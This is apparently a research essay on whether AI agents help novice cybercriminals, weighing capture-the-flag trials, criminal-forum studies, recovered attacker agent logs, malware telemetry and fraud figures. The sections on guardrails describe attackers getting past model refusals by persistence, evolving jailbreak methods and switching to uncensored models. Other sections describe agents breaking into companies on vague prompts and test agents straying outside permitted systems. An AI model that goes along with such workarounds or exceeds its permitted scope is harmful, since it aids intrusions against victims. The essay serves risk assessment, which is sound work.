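This is a serious objection to the idea that agents make skill irrelevant, but the agent made only one solo run. Even if it could succeed in three runs out of ten, it would fail a single run 70% of the time, and a criminal can try again for very little money. Stronger models have also completed long simulated attacks alone in AISI's tests, so the best of them may already need less human guidance.

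### Whether experts gain more than beginners

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, has much more data but did not randomly assign who used AI. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 offered 36 challenges over 72 hours. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

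Of the AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, or almost three-quarters. Of the human-only teams, 441 did, which is less than half. Hack The Box puts the AI teams' overall advantage in solving challenges at 3.2 times, but the advantage shrank among better teams:

| Teams compared | AI teams' advantage in solving challenges |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
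| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

Speed shows the opposite pattern. In the top 5%, the AI teams solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as the human-only teams. Published accounts disagree about the AI teams as a whole. Hack The Box's report gives them a 43% speed advantage, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

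Mitchell's headline is therefore right only about speed. Weaker teams seem to have solved relatively more challenges with AI, even if they were slower, while the best teams mainly got faster. For a trigger based on novice attacks, solving more challenges is the more worrying gain, because it could mean that beginners can break into systems they couldn't before, even if slowly.

A few challenges that hardly any human team solved could have inflated the 3.2 figure, because Hack The Box divided the AI teams' success rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average success rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

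Teams also chose whether to enter with AI and which tools to use. People who build an agent for a contest are probably keener and more technically able than casual entrants, and they might have done better even without AI. Low-ranked teams weren't necessarily novices either. An experienced team that lost interest after an hour would rank low, and many of the 958 human-only teams may have done that. If Hack The Box applied its percentages within each group, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams.

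The company also concludes that employers should train their staff in both security and AI, which is commercially convenient for it. This is no reason to reject the figures, but its warning about a "productivity illusion" among junior staff deserves some scepticism when applied to crime. A criminal who wants access to a company's files need not care about solving problems without learning anything, as an employer should.

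### What practice targets leave out

All these experiments used prepared targets. A capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, and the player knows they have found it when the hidden text appears. Before most of these experiments took place, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) had objected to relying on such tests.

Real attackers often have to work out for themselves whether something has worked, and AI can mislead them. In Yu and colleagues' study, experts rejected about a quarter of the security weaknesses reported by participants with AI and about a fifth of those reported by participants without it. In one case, the AI called a suspected flaw an account takeover, although nobody had logged in to the account. A novice may waste days on a claim like this that an experienced tester could check.

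The most important omission is active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect and respond to attacks, though this makes a test more expensive and its result dependent on the defenders' skill. Defenders also have AI, so testing attackers alone can exaggerate the change in risk. Agents may also be easy to spot. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 participants with AI strayed onto systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without. Criminals have no permitted area, but an agent that probes everything it can reach gives a security team more chances to notice it.

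Longer exercises only partly solve the problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a seven-step attack on an industrial control system as well as the 32-step attack on a company network. Models got further with more computation, and AISI did not see the gains level off. A novice can therefore make up for some missing skill by paying for more computation. But Sperisen and colleagues expect passive targets like these to become too easy for models as well.

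Real attacks could be easier than the experiments because a criminal can look for the weakest target, while a participant has to attack the system the researchers provide. Suppose an agent has only a 1% chance of getting into any particular company. In a trial, that would look like failure. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they get into could use the agent against 100 of them, and if the chances are independent, it would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

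After a break-in, the attacker still has to turn access into money, which no agent in these experiments attempted, and avoid arrest. A trial cannot show whether a novice would cover their tracks, because participants have permission to attack and nothing to hide. The beginner whose attacks Fadilpašić (2026) describes in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* "left a few gaping holes in his work".

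## What criminal forums and recovered prompt logs show about beginners

Experiments give participants a target and permission to attack it. To learn what beginners do on their own, researchers have read criminal forums and, more recently, the logs that AI agents leave on attackers' computers. Hardly any beginners on the forums seem to have made progress with AI-assisted hacking. The logs, however, show beginners who built working tools and one who reportedly broke into 14 companies.

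### How the forum study worked

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from a plain-language description while paying little attention to the code. They kept threads that began in or after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads, the last from December 2025.

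A topic model, which is software that groups texts with similar content, tracked how interest changed over time. It sorted threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and none of those 11 attracted more than 100 new threads in any month. These counts are too low because the model could not assign every thread to a topic. On six boards devoted to AI, it left 44% of threads unassigned.

The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model flagged the other 2,603 as discussing vibe coding. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the archived forums themselves.

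Four-fifths of the close reading therefore came from threads that a language model had selected. Hughes and colleagues warn that this selection would be misleading by itself, because vibe coding was a fairly rare subject on the forums. The model also labelled 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, but its detailed labels were nearly all wrong, so the study has no reliable count of successes. The selection does make the negative result on novice uplift more convincing, because the researchers found very little success even in the threads where beginners were most likely to report it.

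### What beginners got out of AI before 2026

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that people succeeded in using criminal chatbots to learn, or that beginners succeeded in using them to build working tools. Many users found the chatbots disappointing, and some reported that the code needed an expert's help before it would run. There was still plenty of interest, with people asking for free access, posting their chatbot conversations and speculating about the future of hacking.

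Much of this activity seems to have been social. The researchers compare it to buying trivial hacking services and guides, which newcomers do partly to feel that they belong. They also doubt that chatbots will replace forums as teachers, because newcomers want company and an identity as much as instruction. Their doubt is plausible, but it matters less if an AI agent carries out the attack, because the user then does not need to learn to hack.

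Ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT were more useful, mostly to people who could already program. Most success stories came from users' day jobs or hobbies. For hacking, people still relied on ready-made scripts, which their makers sell at first and often give away once they work less well. One user said that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it. Experienced members also mocked beginners' efforts. When one user shared an AI-assisted method for disguising malware, another replied that a security analyst could finish work in an hour a day if this was the next generation of malware.

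Other forum research suggests the same. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, from late 2024, describes a prominent forum user accusing another of "misleading noobs" with ChatGPT code that did not work. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that people who could easily buy access to AI models were asking each other for help with basic setup.

Nearly half of the threads Dupont and colleagues studied came from XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members or require an invitation. One XSS user complained that AI often fails to understand what a programmer is trying to build. On Dread, another user conceded that AI had lowered the barrier a little, but said it gave beginners a "false impression" that they could write whatever they wanted. A user of another forum found AI a huge time saver and was frightened by the thought of a beginner having it, but didn't report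 anything a beginner had done. The similar results suggest that Hughes and colleagues did not miss widespread success simply because they studied forums that anyone can join.

Low-skilled people did use AI for fraud and spam. They filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and wrote messages for romance scams. Even this took a lot of manual work, and few people made a living from it. These schemes can do serious harm, but they do not involve breaking into computers, so they would count towards a trigger only under a very broad definition of cyberattack.

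### Claude arrives on the forums

The revised version of the study adds data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. From January, coding with Claude became common on the forums, as it did in the software industry. People mostly used it to write the ordinary software that a criminal business needs, rather than hacking tools. Newcomers complained that they could get nothing useful from it. Others announced finished projects, then found that they could not make money from them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who were already skilled used AI coding effectively.

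The complaints are ambiguous, though, because people whose programs work have less reason to post. The researchers also saw many more complaints about technical debt, the difficulty of fixing or extending hastily written code. Someone with that problem usually has a program that once ran, so the rise could mean that more beginners were partly succeeding.

The evidence for 2026 is also thinner. The researchers read a new sample of 575 threads, but 548 came from a set selected by a language model, a method they had earlier called misleading by itself. The sample ends before people could download the strongest open models of late 2026. The study is much better evidence about beginners with chatbots in 2024 and 2025 than about beginners with today's agents.

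The researchers have changed their wording slightly. In the peer-reviewed version, Hughes and colleagues wrote that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" in coding for cybercrime, and that even complaining about the rise of the AI-dependent criminal might overstate the disruption so far. In the revised version, they accept that AI multiplies the abilities of skilled users and describe an "intensification and scaling" of existing criminal services, but their conclusion about beginners is the same. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* advised industry "don't panic yet", and the revised study still recommends not panicking.

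### Was skill ever the bottleneck?

Hughes and colleagues explain the disappointing results by arguing that technical skill was rarely what held cybercriminals back. Most criminals use tools that other people wrote. Their time goes on running servers, finding customers, avoiding detection and turning what they steal into money. If programming is a small part of the work, faster programming cannot help them much. A standard formula shows why:

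output compared with before = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Here *f* is the share of working time spent on programming and *s* is how many times faster AI makes it. Suppose a criminal business spends a tenth of its time on programming and AI makes that part ten times faster. The business then gets only about 10% more done. If programming took no time, the gain would still be just 11%.

*All the Pieces Matter!* offers some support from the darknet forum Dread. Its researchers searched nine fraud-related boards and found 62% of the AI mentions on the hacking board. The money-laundering board had only five AI mentions in more than 11,000 posts and comments, even though its posts typically drew more replies than those on any other subject. People thus seem to need a lot of help with laundering but seldom mention AI when discussing it. However, the researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT"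 and "deepfake", so they would have missed anyone who used AI for laundering without naming it.

The bottleneck argument is convincing for established criminal businesses, but less so for beginners. AI only saves time for a business that already has a programmer. The formula does not cover people who cannot program, who may become able to do things they could not do before. Ready-made tools make up for some of their missing skill, but an agent can also adapt those tools to a target and fix them when they fail. Vandals and hacktivists also don't need to launder money, since they succeed as soon as the data is public or the website is down.

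The 2026 data also weakens the argument, though Hughes and colleagues do not dwell on this. They found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services up to the end of 2025, but some after that, mostly about using them for "boring" administration, maintenance and running bots. If administration really is the bottleneck, agents have started to work on it. People who already run a criminal business will probably benefit first, so this would increase cybercrime without necessarily helping novices.

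The researchers suspect that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may come through unemployment, if it pushes skilled programmers out of legitimate jobs and into crime. That would be another real harm that doesn't involve AI helping novices.

### What the attackers' own logs contain

AI coding tools save what their users type, often on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of these logs from attackers who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. The logs can show what a person asked for, what the AI did and sometimes whether it worked. Forum posts seldom show all of this, and people may boast or lie in them.

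Talos judged how skilled some of the attackers were from their requests, code and mistakes:

| Attacker | Skill, as judged by Talos | What AI contributed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | little understanding of programming | wrote the tool | basic functions worked, but repairs were a constant struggle |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly with permission for some of the work | junior to intermediate in security, weaker at programming | ran more than 500 commands and wrote attack code | about 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, without a successful login |
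| Operator of a bulk email scheme | intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate at programming | built and ran the whole system | mail went out, but a lasting fault led Gmail to restrict it |
| Probably French-speaking thief of passwords and source code | intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate at programming | turned public research into an automated attack system | collected data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 |

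More advanced attackers got far more out of AI. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, which could find a victim, break in and secure lasting access without supervision. The toolkit ran several campaigns over a few months and compromised multiple victims, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos concludes that a person's existing skill largely determines how much they can do with AI. Unskilled users could build malicious projects that technically worked, but they struggled to improve or update them.

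This agrees with the forum study about who gains most, but not about whether beginners gain anything. The builder of the traffic-flooding tool got a working program without understanding it, which is more than Hughes and colleagues found any beginner had done. Still, the uplift may have been small, because the builder already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions to send the traffic, and anyone can rent a similar attack for a modest sum.

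The French-speaking thief did more damage and illustrates a problem with the word "novice". This person knew how to run an attack and manage stolen data but was a mediocre programmer, and AI made up for that weakness. Several of Talos's other subjects had similarly uneven skills. An agent can make such people considerably more dangerous, but a trigger limited to complete beginners would exclude them.

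Finding AI on an attacker's computer does not prove that AI made the attack possible. One Turkish-speaking attacker secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once. The attacker constantly consulted AI about running servers, but Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly linked the AI to the mining tools. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server that held Claude Code and records of more than 900 successful break-ins. In iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, a member of the investigating team says that separate scanning software carried out the break-ins. The operator used Claude to understand and fix code, and "did not read as unsophisticated".

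The strongest case that AI helps novices comes from OALABS, a security research group that recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a single attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that this person often typed only vague requests. Claude then researched the targets, identified possible flaws, wrote the attack code and checked whether it had gained access. Talos's least skilled subjects achieved nothing comparable.

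If OALABS is right about the attacker's ability, this is a case of realised uplift, and probably the clearest so far. A competent but lazy hacker might also write vague requests, but the attacker's other behaviour makes that explanation less likely. According to Fadilpašić, the logs revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa, which professionals usually try harder to hide. Someone with money could have bought access to a few hacked companies instead, but it is doubtful that a beginner working alone could have broken into 14 with ready-made scripts. The case is a single but serious exception to the forum study's negative findings.

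### Do guardrails stop beginners?

The two main sources disagree about how well guardrails work. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum users had trouble getting around them, and that a method usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Many users turned to running open models on their own computers, though these models were slower and much less capable. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that guardrails hinder beginners, and admit that the conclusion is surprising for a paper so critical of the AI industry. Talos found that guardrails gave little protection and that most of the attackers it studied got past them without sophisticated techniques. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for better, though he acknowledged that the models also have to serve people who look for security flaws legitimately.

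The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Talos mostly asks whether the model eventually did what the attacker wanted. Hughes and colleagues ask whether guardrails add enough difficulty and delay to keep people from using AI for crime on a large scale. The traffic-flooding tool fits both accounts. The model wrote the basic program, so its guardrails failed. But it then refused so often that the builder, who could not repair the program alone, had to keep arguing with it. Participants in the RAND trial similarly met refusals and made repeated attempts.

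Who ends up in the sample matters even more. Suppose 1,000 beginners try to use AI for an attack, and guardrails make 900 of them give up. Many of those 900 complain on forums. The other 100 build something, and a few carelessly leave their files online. Researchers who study those files will find that guardrails failed almost every time, even though they stopped 90% of the beginners. The real share could be much lower than in this invented example. But someone who gives up after two refusals is unlikely to leave an exposed server full of attack tools, so Talos's evidence cannot measure how many people guardrails deter.

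Talos's own cases also suggest that guardrails held back unskilled users more than skilled ones. Talos describes someone, either a novice or a person with bad intentions, who hoped to earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The model frequently refused this person's requests and required proof of permission. In the Hephaestus operation, Talos found almost no sign of refusals. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast fits what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported about their own models' refusals.

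It is still unclear why forum users were trading increasingly elaborate methods in 2026 while Talos's attackers managed without them. Forum users may have wanted a way to unlock a model for any request, whereas an attacker in the middle of a job needs help only with the next task. Many forum members also enjoy defeating guardrails for its own sake. Neither study tested these explanations.

People can also get around a model's refusals by switching to an uncensored model. A Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's report spent a long time trying to persuade an ordinary model to look for flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram. After it refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The guardrails delayed the attacker but did not protect the victims.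 The attacker was probably not a complete beginner, having set up a permanent agent with its own memory and detailed instructions.

A beginner could make the same switch. Forum users who tried it in 2024 and 2025 got much worse results, which was a large part of the difficulty Hughes and colleagues observed. Open models have improved so much since then that guardrails on commercial models probably hinder a determined beginner less than the forum study suggests, though these guardrails may still deter the many people who are merely curious.

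### Who is missing from the evidence

Hughes and colleagues argue that even if successful criminals keep quiet, their success would show, because somebody would start selling tools, guides or services based on it. This is a good argument about malware, which people can package and sell, but it is weaker for AI agents, which anyone can get by subscribing. Hughes and colleagues also report that when forum users asked for certain automated tools, others usually told them to use an AI company's own product. If criminals can buy what they need from a legitimate company, the lack of a criminal market for it is only weak evidence that they aren't succeeding.

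The amount of discussion is also a poor guide because a low number of threads could mean either that a method has failed or that it has become routine. Talk about using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early in the study and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of success, because people stopped discussing the methods once they worked. But they treat the shortage of talk about hacking with AI as a sign that it was not working. The distinction is reasonable, since the spammers shared successes before they went quiet and the hackers did not.

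Open forums attract many low-level users, which makes them useful for studying beginners, though less so for studying organised crime. But most of those beginners leave few traces. On Dread, the 9% of users who took part in at least three of the six stages of fraud wrote nearly half of all the posts and comments. The typical user outside that group posted twice, within a single day. Many of these people were presumably newcomers, and nobody knows what they did next.

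Beginners may also be leaving the forums or never joining them. Someone who can ask an AI agent why a script failed has less need to ask strangers, who might ridicule them. Hughes and colleagues describe complaints about falling traffic and an ageing membership, and acknowledge that activity may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. The beginners who remain could be those AI helps least, or those who most enjoy the social side of forums.

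The recovered logs have nearly the opposite weakness, because they come from people who got far enough to have something worth finding and were careless enough to leave it exposed. Carelessness probably makes unskilled attackers easier to catch, so the logs may overstate the share of beginners among attackers who use AI. Talos also chose its examples to show a range of behaviour and does not state how many attackers it examined, so its cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Cisco sells security products and would benefit if companies took Biasini's advice not to trust AI developers' guardrails.

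A beginner who used an agent to break into a company, told nobody and deleted the files afterwards would not appear in the forums or the logs. The victim might have the only record of the attack.

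## How much AI-assisted crime reaches victims

Victims can see whether an attack did any damage, which forum researchers and AI developers usually cannot. Few victims publish what they saw, so most of the evidence comes from security companies, which tend to count the early stages of attacks rather than losses.

A malicious file or message goes through several stages before it hurts anyone. Somebody makes it, it reaches a person or a computer, it gets past the defences there, and the attacker turns the result into money or damage. The number of victims is roughly:

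victims = attempts × share that arrive × share that get past defences × share that the attacker can exploit

AI can greatly increase the number of attempts without increasing the number of victims much. Suppose beginners with AI made ten times as many malicious files as everyone else combined, but each of their files was a hundredth as likely to harm anyone. The number of victims would rise by a tenth.

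| Stage | What people count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Making | files in public collections, banned AI accounts | whether anyone used the file |
| Arrival | files found on customers' machines, attacks that security software blocked | people without that software, files it does not recognise |
| Break-in | cases that investigators work on | victims who never notice or never ask for help |
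| Loss | complaints to the police, ransom payments | victims who keep quiet, and usually whether the attacker used AI |

Anthropic's banned accounts, for example, belong in the first row. The strictest meaning of "widespread" is widespread harm to victims, and showing that requires evidence from the last row.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers the first two stages. The company collected 405 AI-linked files from its own malware-testing service, published research and VirusTotal, a public website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. It then searched for exact copies on computers running its security software and found 12 of the files (3%), all of which the software had blocked.

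A file counted as "AI-linked" if AI had helped to write it, ran inside it, helped to deliver it or merely featured in its branding. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify because its filename contained "ChatGPT". The files that never turned up on customers' machines were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware disguised as an AI product. Some of the demonstration ransomware listed a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can collect.

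Eight of the 12 files that turned up were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research groups think a language model partly wrote. The other four have a looser link to AI. One was a fake recipe app, and another was listed because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. Unit 42 also argues that building seven versions of FunkSec in six days suggests AI assistance. This is weak evidence, because any programmer can rebuild a program with small changes several times a day.

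The recipe app reached more than 50 organisations and set off more than 9,600 alerts, the most of any file in the study. In a count of files, it has the same weight as a demonstration that was never used outside a laboratory.

### Why 3% is not a low rate

Three in a hundred is reassuring only if a larger share of ordinary malware reaches victims. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest thing to an ordinary rate. The researchers searched for a year of VirusTotal files, ending in December 2021, in records from tens of millions of Windows computers protected by a large security company. Of the files that at least one antivirus program had flagged, 1.8% appeared on those computers, compared with 1.2% of the files that four or more programs had flagged.

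The AI-linked files reached real machines at least as often as ordinary malware had, but the difference means little. With only 405 files, the true rate could be about 2% to 5%, and eight of the 12 hits belong to one family. The two studies also covered different companies' customers in different years, and self-altering worms and viruses fill VirusTotal with files that few people encounter. Still, the 3% rate is not evidence that AI-linked malware reaches people unusually rarely.

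Van Liebergen and colleagues also looked in VirusTotal for the malicious files that the security company had detected. They found that 11.9 million of these files were missing from that year's VirusTotal data. In a random sample of a million of the missing files, 89% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. A study that starts from public collections, as Unit 42's largely did, will therefore miss most of the malware on real machines.

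Another problem is that Unit 42's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before it published the study. It could not have found any file made after that date, and the agents that solved RAND's harder challenges also came after it. Unit 42's conclusion that malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to get past defences is too strong for data this old, especially since all the customers in the data had bought good protection.

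A much larger count, from another security company, Arctic Wolf, has different weaknesses. The company searched malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026 and found 22,331 files with traces of AI authorship, such as tutorial-style comments, emojis and leftover citation markers from DeepSeek. It linked only 1.4% of them to known groups or targeted attacks and attributed the rest to "unknown or lower-skill actors". That category could include skilled criminals whom nobody has identified. Some of the files could not run at all, which suggests that beginners made them but also means that those files harmed nobody.

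### What Kaspersky counted

On 30 July, the security company Kaspersky (2026) released figures for the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa. In the first half of the year, its software stopped 5.7 million web-based attacks in South Africa, and 22.8% of its users in Türkiye encountered at least one web threat. These figures cover every web threat the software recognised, whether or not attackers used AI. In the same announcement, Kaspersky describes AI as transforming attackers' operations. Its evidence consists of two named campaigns, FunkSec and a 2025 operation called RevengeHotels, in which attackers used language models to write some of the code.

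Kaspersky's other figures for 2026 show little sign of a large increase in attacks. On 3 August the company reported that most categories of threat in the region had declined over the past year, although in the Middle East spyware attacks had risen by 11% and attacks with password stealers by 12%. Later that month, it reported that the share of industrial computers on which it had blocked malicious files was at its lowest since 2022. If large numbers of beginners were spreading crude AI-written malware, these figures would probably have risen. They would not reveal a smaller number of attackers whose tools went undetected.

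Kaspersky also counted more than 92,000 attacks in early 2026 that disguised malware as AI services, about half of them as ChatGPT. The attackers may not have used AI themselves.

### AI-written code inside a victim's network

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an attack that got much further than most of the files in these collections. On 3 June 2026 an attacker logged in to an organisation's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later they brought in a legitimate cloud-storage program that criminals often use to copy data out, followed by a known tool for finding more shared folders.

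The script almost certainly came from a chatbot. It had "FULLY FIXED" in its title, tried five ways to find the same server, and produced a neat web page summarising the theft. The attacker had also left in a placeholder server name that the AI had supplied.

This could be the work of a novice who did not understand the code, or of a busy criminal who did not bother to read it. In either case, AI's contribution was modest. Free tools already map networks, and the attacker got in with stolen credentials that AI did not supply. A new script's main advantage is that security software has no record of it, though the software can still detect it by its behaviour. Huntress writes that AI "isn't changing the game by any means" in this incident, and the evidence supports that better than it supports the company's later conclusion that AI lets unsophisticated attackers generate highly capable tools.

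It also exposes a gap in Unit 42's method. The script was new and will probably never appear again in the same form, so a search for exact copies of known files would not have found it.

Other investigations have found attackers using AI at earlier stages of an attack. Rapid7 followed an alert about a malicious file that a user had run and found the attacker's delivery server, where the attacker had used generative AI to prepare and test ways of delivering malware. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack on a customer in which an AI agent system exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. A Unit 42 executive estimated that this would once have taken at least ten days. That is a large saving of labour, but it doesn't show whether the attacker could have done the work without AI.

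### Phishing

Phishing needs less skill than almost any other attack, so help for novices ought to show up there early. The best-known controlled test is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email:

| Kind of email | Share of people who clicked the link |
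|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with a person checking it | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the 42-point gap between the generic and AI-written emails has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the effect is real. The match with the experts is less certain, because the margin there is about 28 points and AI could be a good deal better or worse than they are. Even so, AI did much better here than the early criminal chatbots, whose phishing emails people spotted more easily than older phishing emails.

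Much of the gain probably comes from personal details. A patient beginner could look these up by hand for one target but not for thousands, so AI helps most when attacking many targets. However, the researchers built the tool themselves, and a novice would need to find or make something similar. A click also causes no loss until the victim hands over a password or runs a file and the attacker makes use of it.

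Investigators' figures do not show email phishing becoming the main way intrusions begin. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that email phishing began 6% of the intrusions in the security company Mandiant's 2026 report, while voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, began 11%. These shares can fall even if the number of phishing intrusions stays the same. If 60 of 600 intrusions start with a phishing email, the share is 10%. If other kinds of intrusion then raise the total to 1,000, the share falls to 6%, although 60 still start with a phishing email. Mandiant's cases are also weak evidence about frauds against ordinary people.

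AI could be part of the rise in voice phishing, since Sophos found criminals advertising voice bots that apparently had satisfied customers. But a well-written phishing message is not evidence that a beginner sent it, since Google reports that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia also use language models for research and for writing phishing messages.

### Fraud losses

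Of these measures, financial losses are the closest to harm, but AI's part in them is particularly hard to establish. Official totals, such as the FBI's, rely heavily on victims' complaints, and victims often cannot know whether a criminal used AI to write a message, so they may report AI-assisted fraud as ordinary fraud.

It is just as easy to overcount AI-assisted crime. Sophos investigated a case in which a British victim lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake investment platform that supposedly used AI. The fraudsters spent months giving "lessons" about AI in a messaging app, and when the victim mentioned having almost £20,000 in cash at home, they sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours. Different people seem to have played the scam's various characters, working from prepared scripts. A victim might reasonably call this AI-related fraud, but its success depended on an organised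 workforce, and there is no sign that AI helped a beginner carry it out.

Some frauds seem to have grown because AI makes content easier to produce. In Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security says that advertising-fraud campaigns used to involve tens of apps and now involve hundreds. This is good evidence that campaigns have grown, but not that there are more fraudsters or that they are less skilled, since one experienced group can publish all of the apps.

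### Breaches, ransomware and official assessments

Breach and ransomware reports mostly show attacks getting faster. Unit 42's 2026 incident report covers more than 750 cases in 50 countries. According to Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, the time attackers took to steal data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes, possibly with AI's help. Faster theft looks more like the work of practised criminals than of beginners. If novices were entering cybercrime in large numbers, the reports might show more attackers, cruder methods or more failed attempts.

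Ransomware counts have also become harder to interpret. MSP Channel reports that the share of incidents in which attackers used encryption fell from 92% to 78%, as more of them only stole data. Extortion without encryption needs one less piece of malware, which could suit beginners. Anyone who counts only encrypted systems will miss these attacks. Sophos cites the security company GuidePoint's finding that less mature attackers still make only rudimentary use of AI.

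According to Sophos, Verizon's 2026 breach report includes PromptLock among its cases. This example can mislead readers because PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as AI-powered ransomware, was most likely an academic demonstration. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) concludes that AI-enabled threats became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to existing methods.

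Official assessments are more likely to mention novices. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would make it easier for novice criminals and hacktivists to get into systems and gather information, and that this would probably add to ransomware within two years. In its 2025 assessment, the agency expected AI-enabled tools to spread to a wider range of attackers by 2027. These forecasts deserve some weight because the agency can draw on secret intelligence, but they are not evidence that the predicted changes happened.

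Sophos reports that in June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous security flaws, citing AI as one reason attackers were exploiting new flaws sooner. The order addresses how fast attackers move, regardless of their skill.

### Why totals cannot settle the matter

AI use often leaves no trace. Kaye points out that compiling an AI-written script removes the tidy comments that give it away. In one of its main cases, Sophos could prove AI use only because the attacker had left the development system on a device Sophos could examine. Sophos believes AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can show.

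Growth figures have the same problem. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks involving AI in 2025 than in 2024. If investigators had recognised AI in 10% of the attacks that used it in 2024 and 19% in 2025, the count would have risen by about that much with no change in the number of such attacks. Attackers' use of AI probably grew a lot, but the 89% figure does not show how much.

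The totals also include skilled criminals' use of AI, which accounts for some of the most impressive cases. The attacker in Sophos's case ran about a dozen AI agents that wrote and tested nearly 80 modules for evading security software. The attacker later deployed ransomware. Check Point Research (2026) describes VoidLink, a malware framework of more than 88,000 lines that an AI agent wrote in under a week. The developer directed and reviewed the work, following detailed specifications.

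Better defenses can also hide an increase in attacks. Suppose novices make 10,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 200 victims. AI then doubles the attempts to 20,000, while better security software halves the success rate to 1%. There are still 200 victims, but without AI the better software would have cut the number to 100.

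## Whether the published thresholds have been crossed

Most of the cyber thresholds that AI companies have published concern how much of an attack a model can automate and how much damage could follow, and do not mention novices. Novices can therefore gain a good deal from AI before any model crosses one of these thresholds, and a model can cross one without helping them. Anyone who says that AI has already crossed the threshold needs to specify which one they mean.

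### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

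OpenAI uses the word "novice" only in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, where it means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI worries there that more people could make a known weapon. In cybersecurity, it worries mainly that automation could multiply the number of attacks criminals already carry out.

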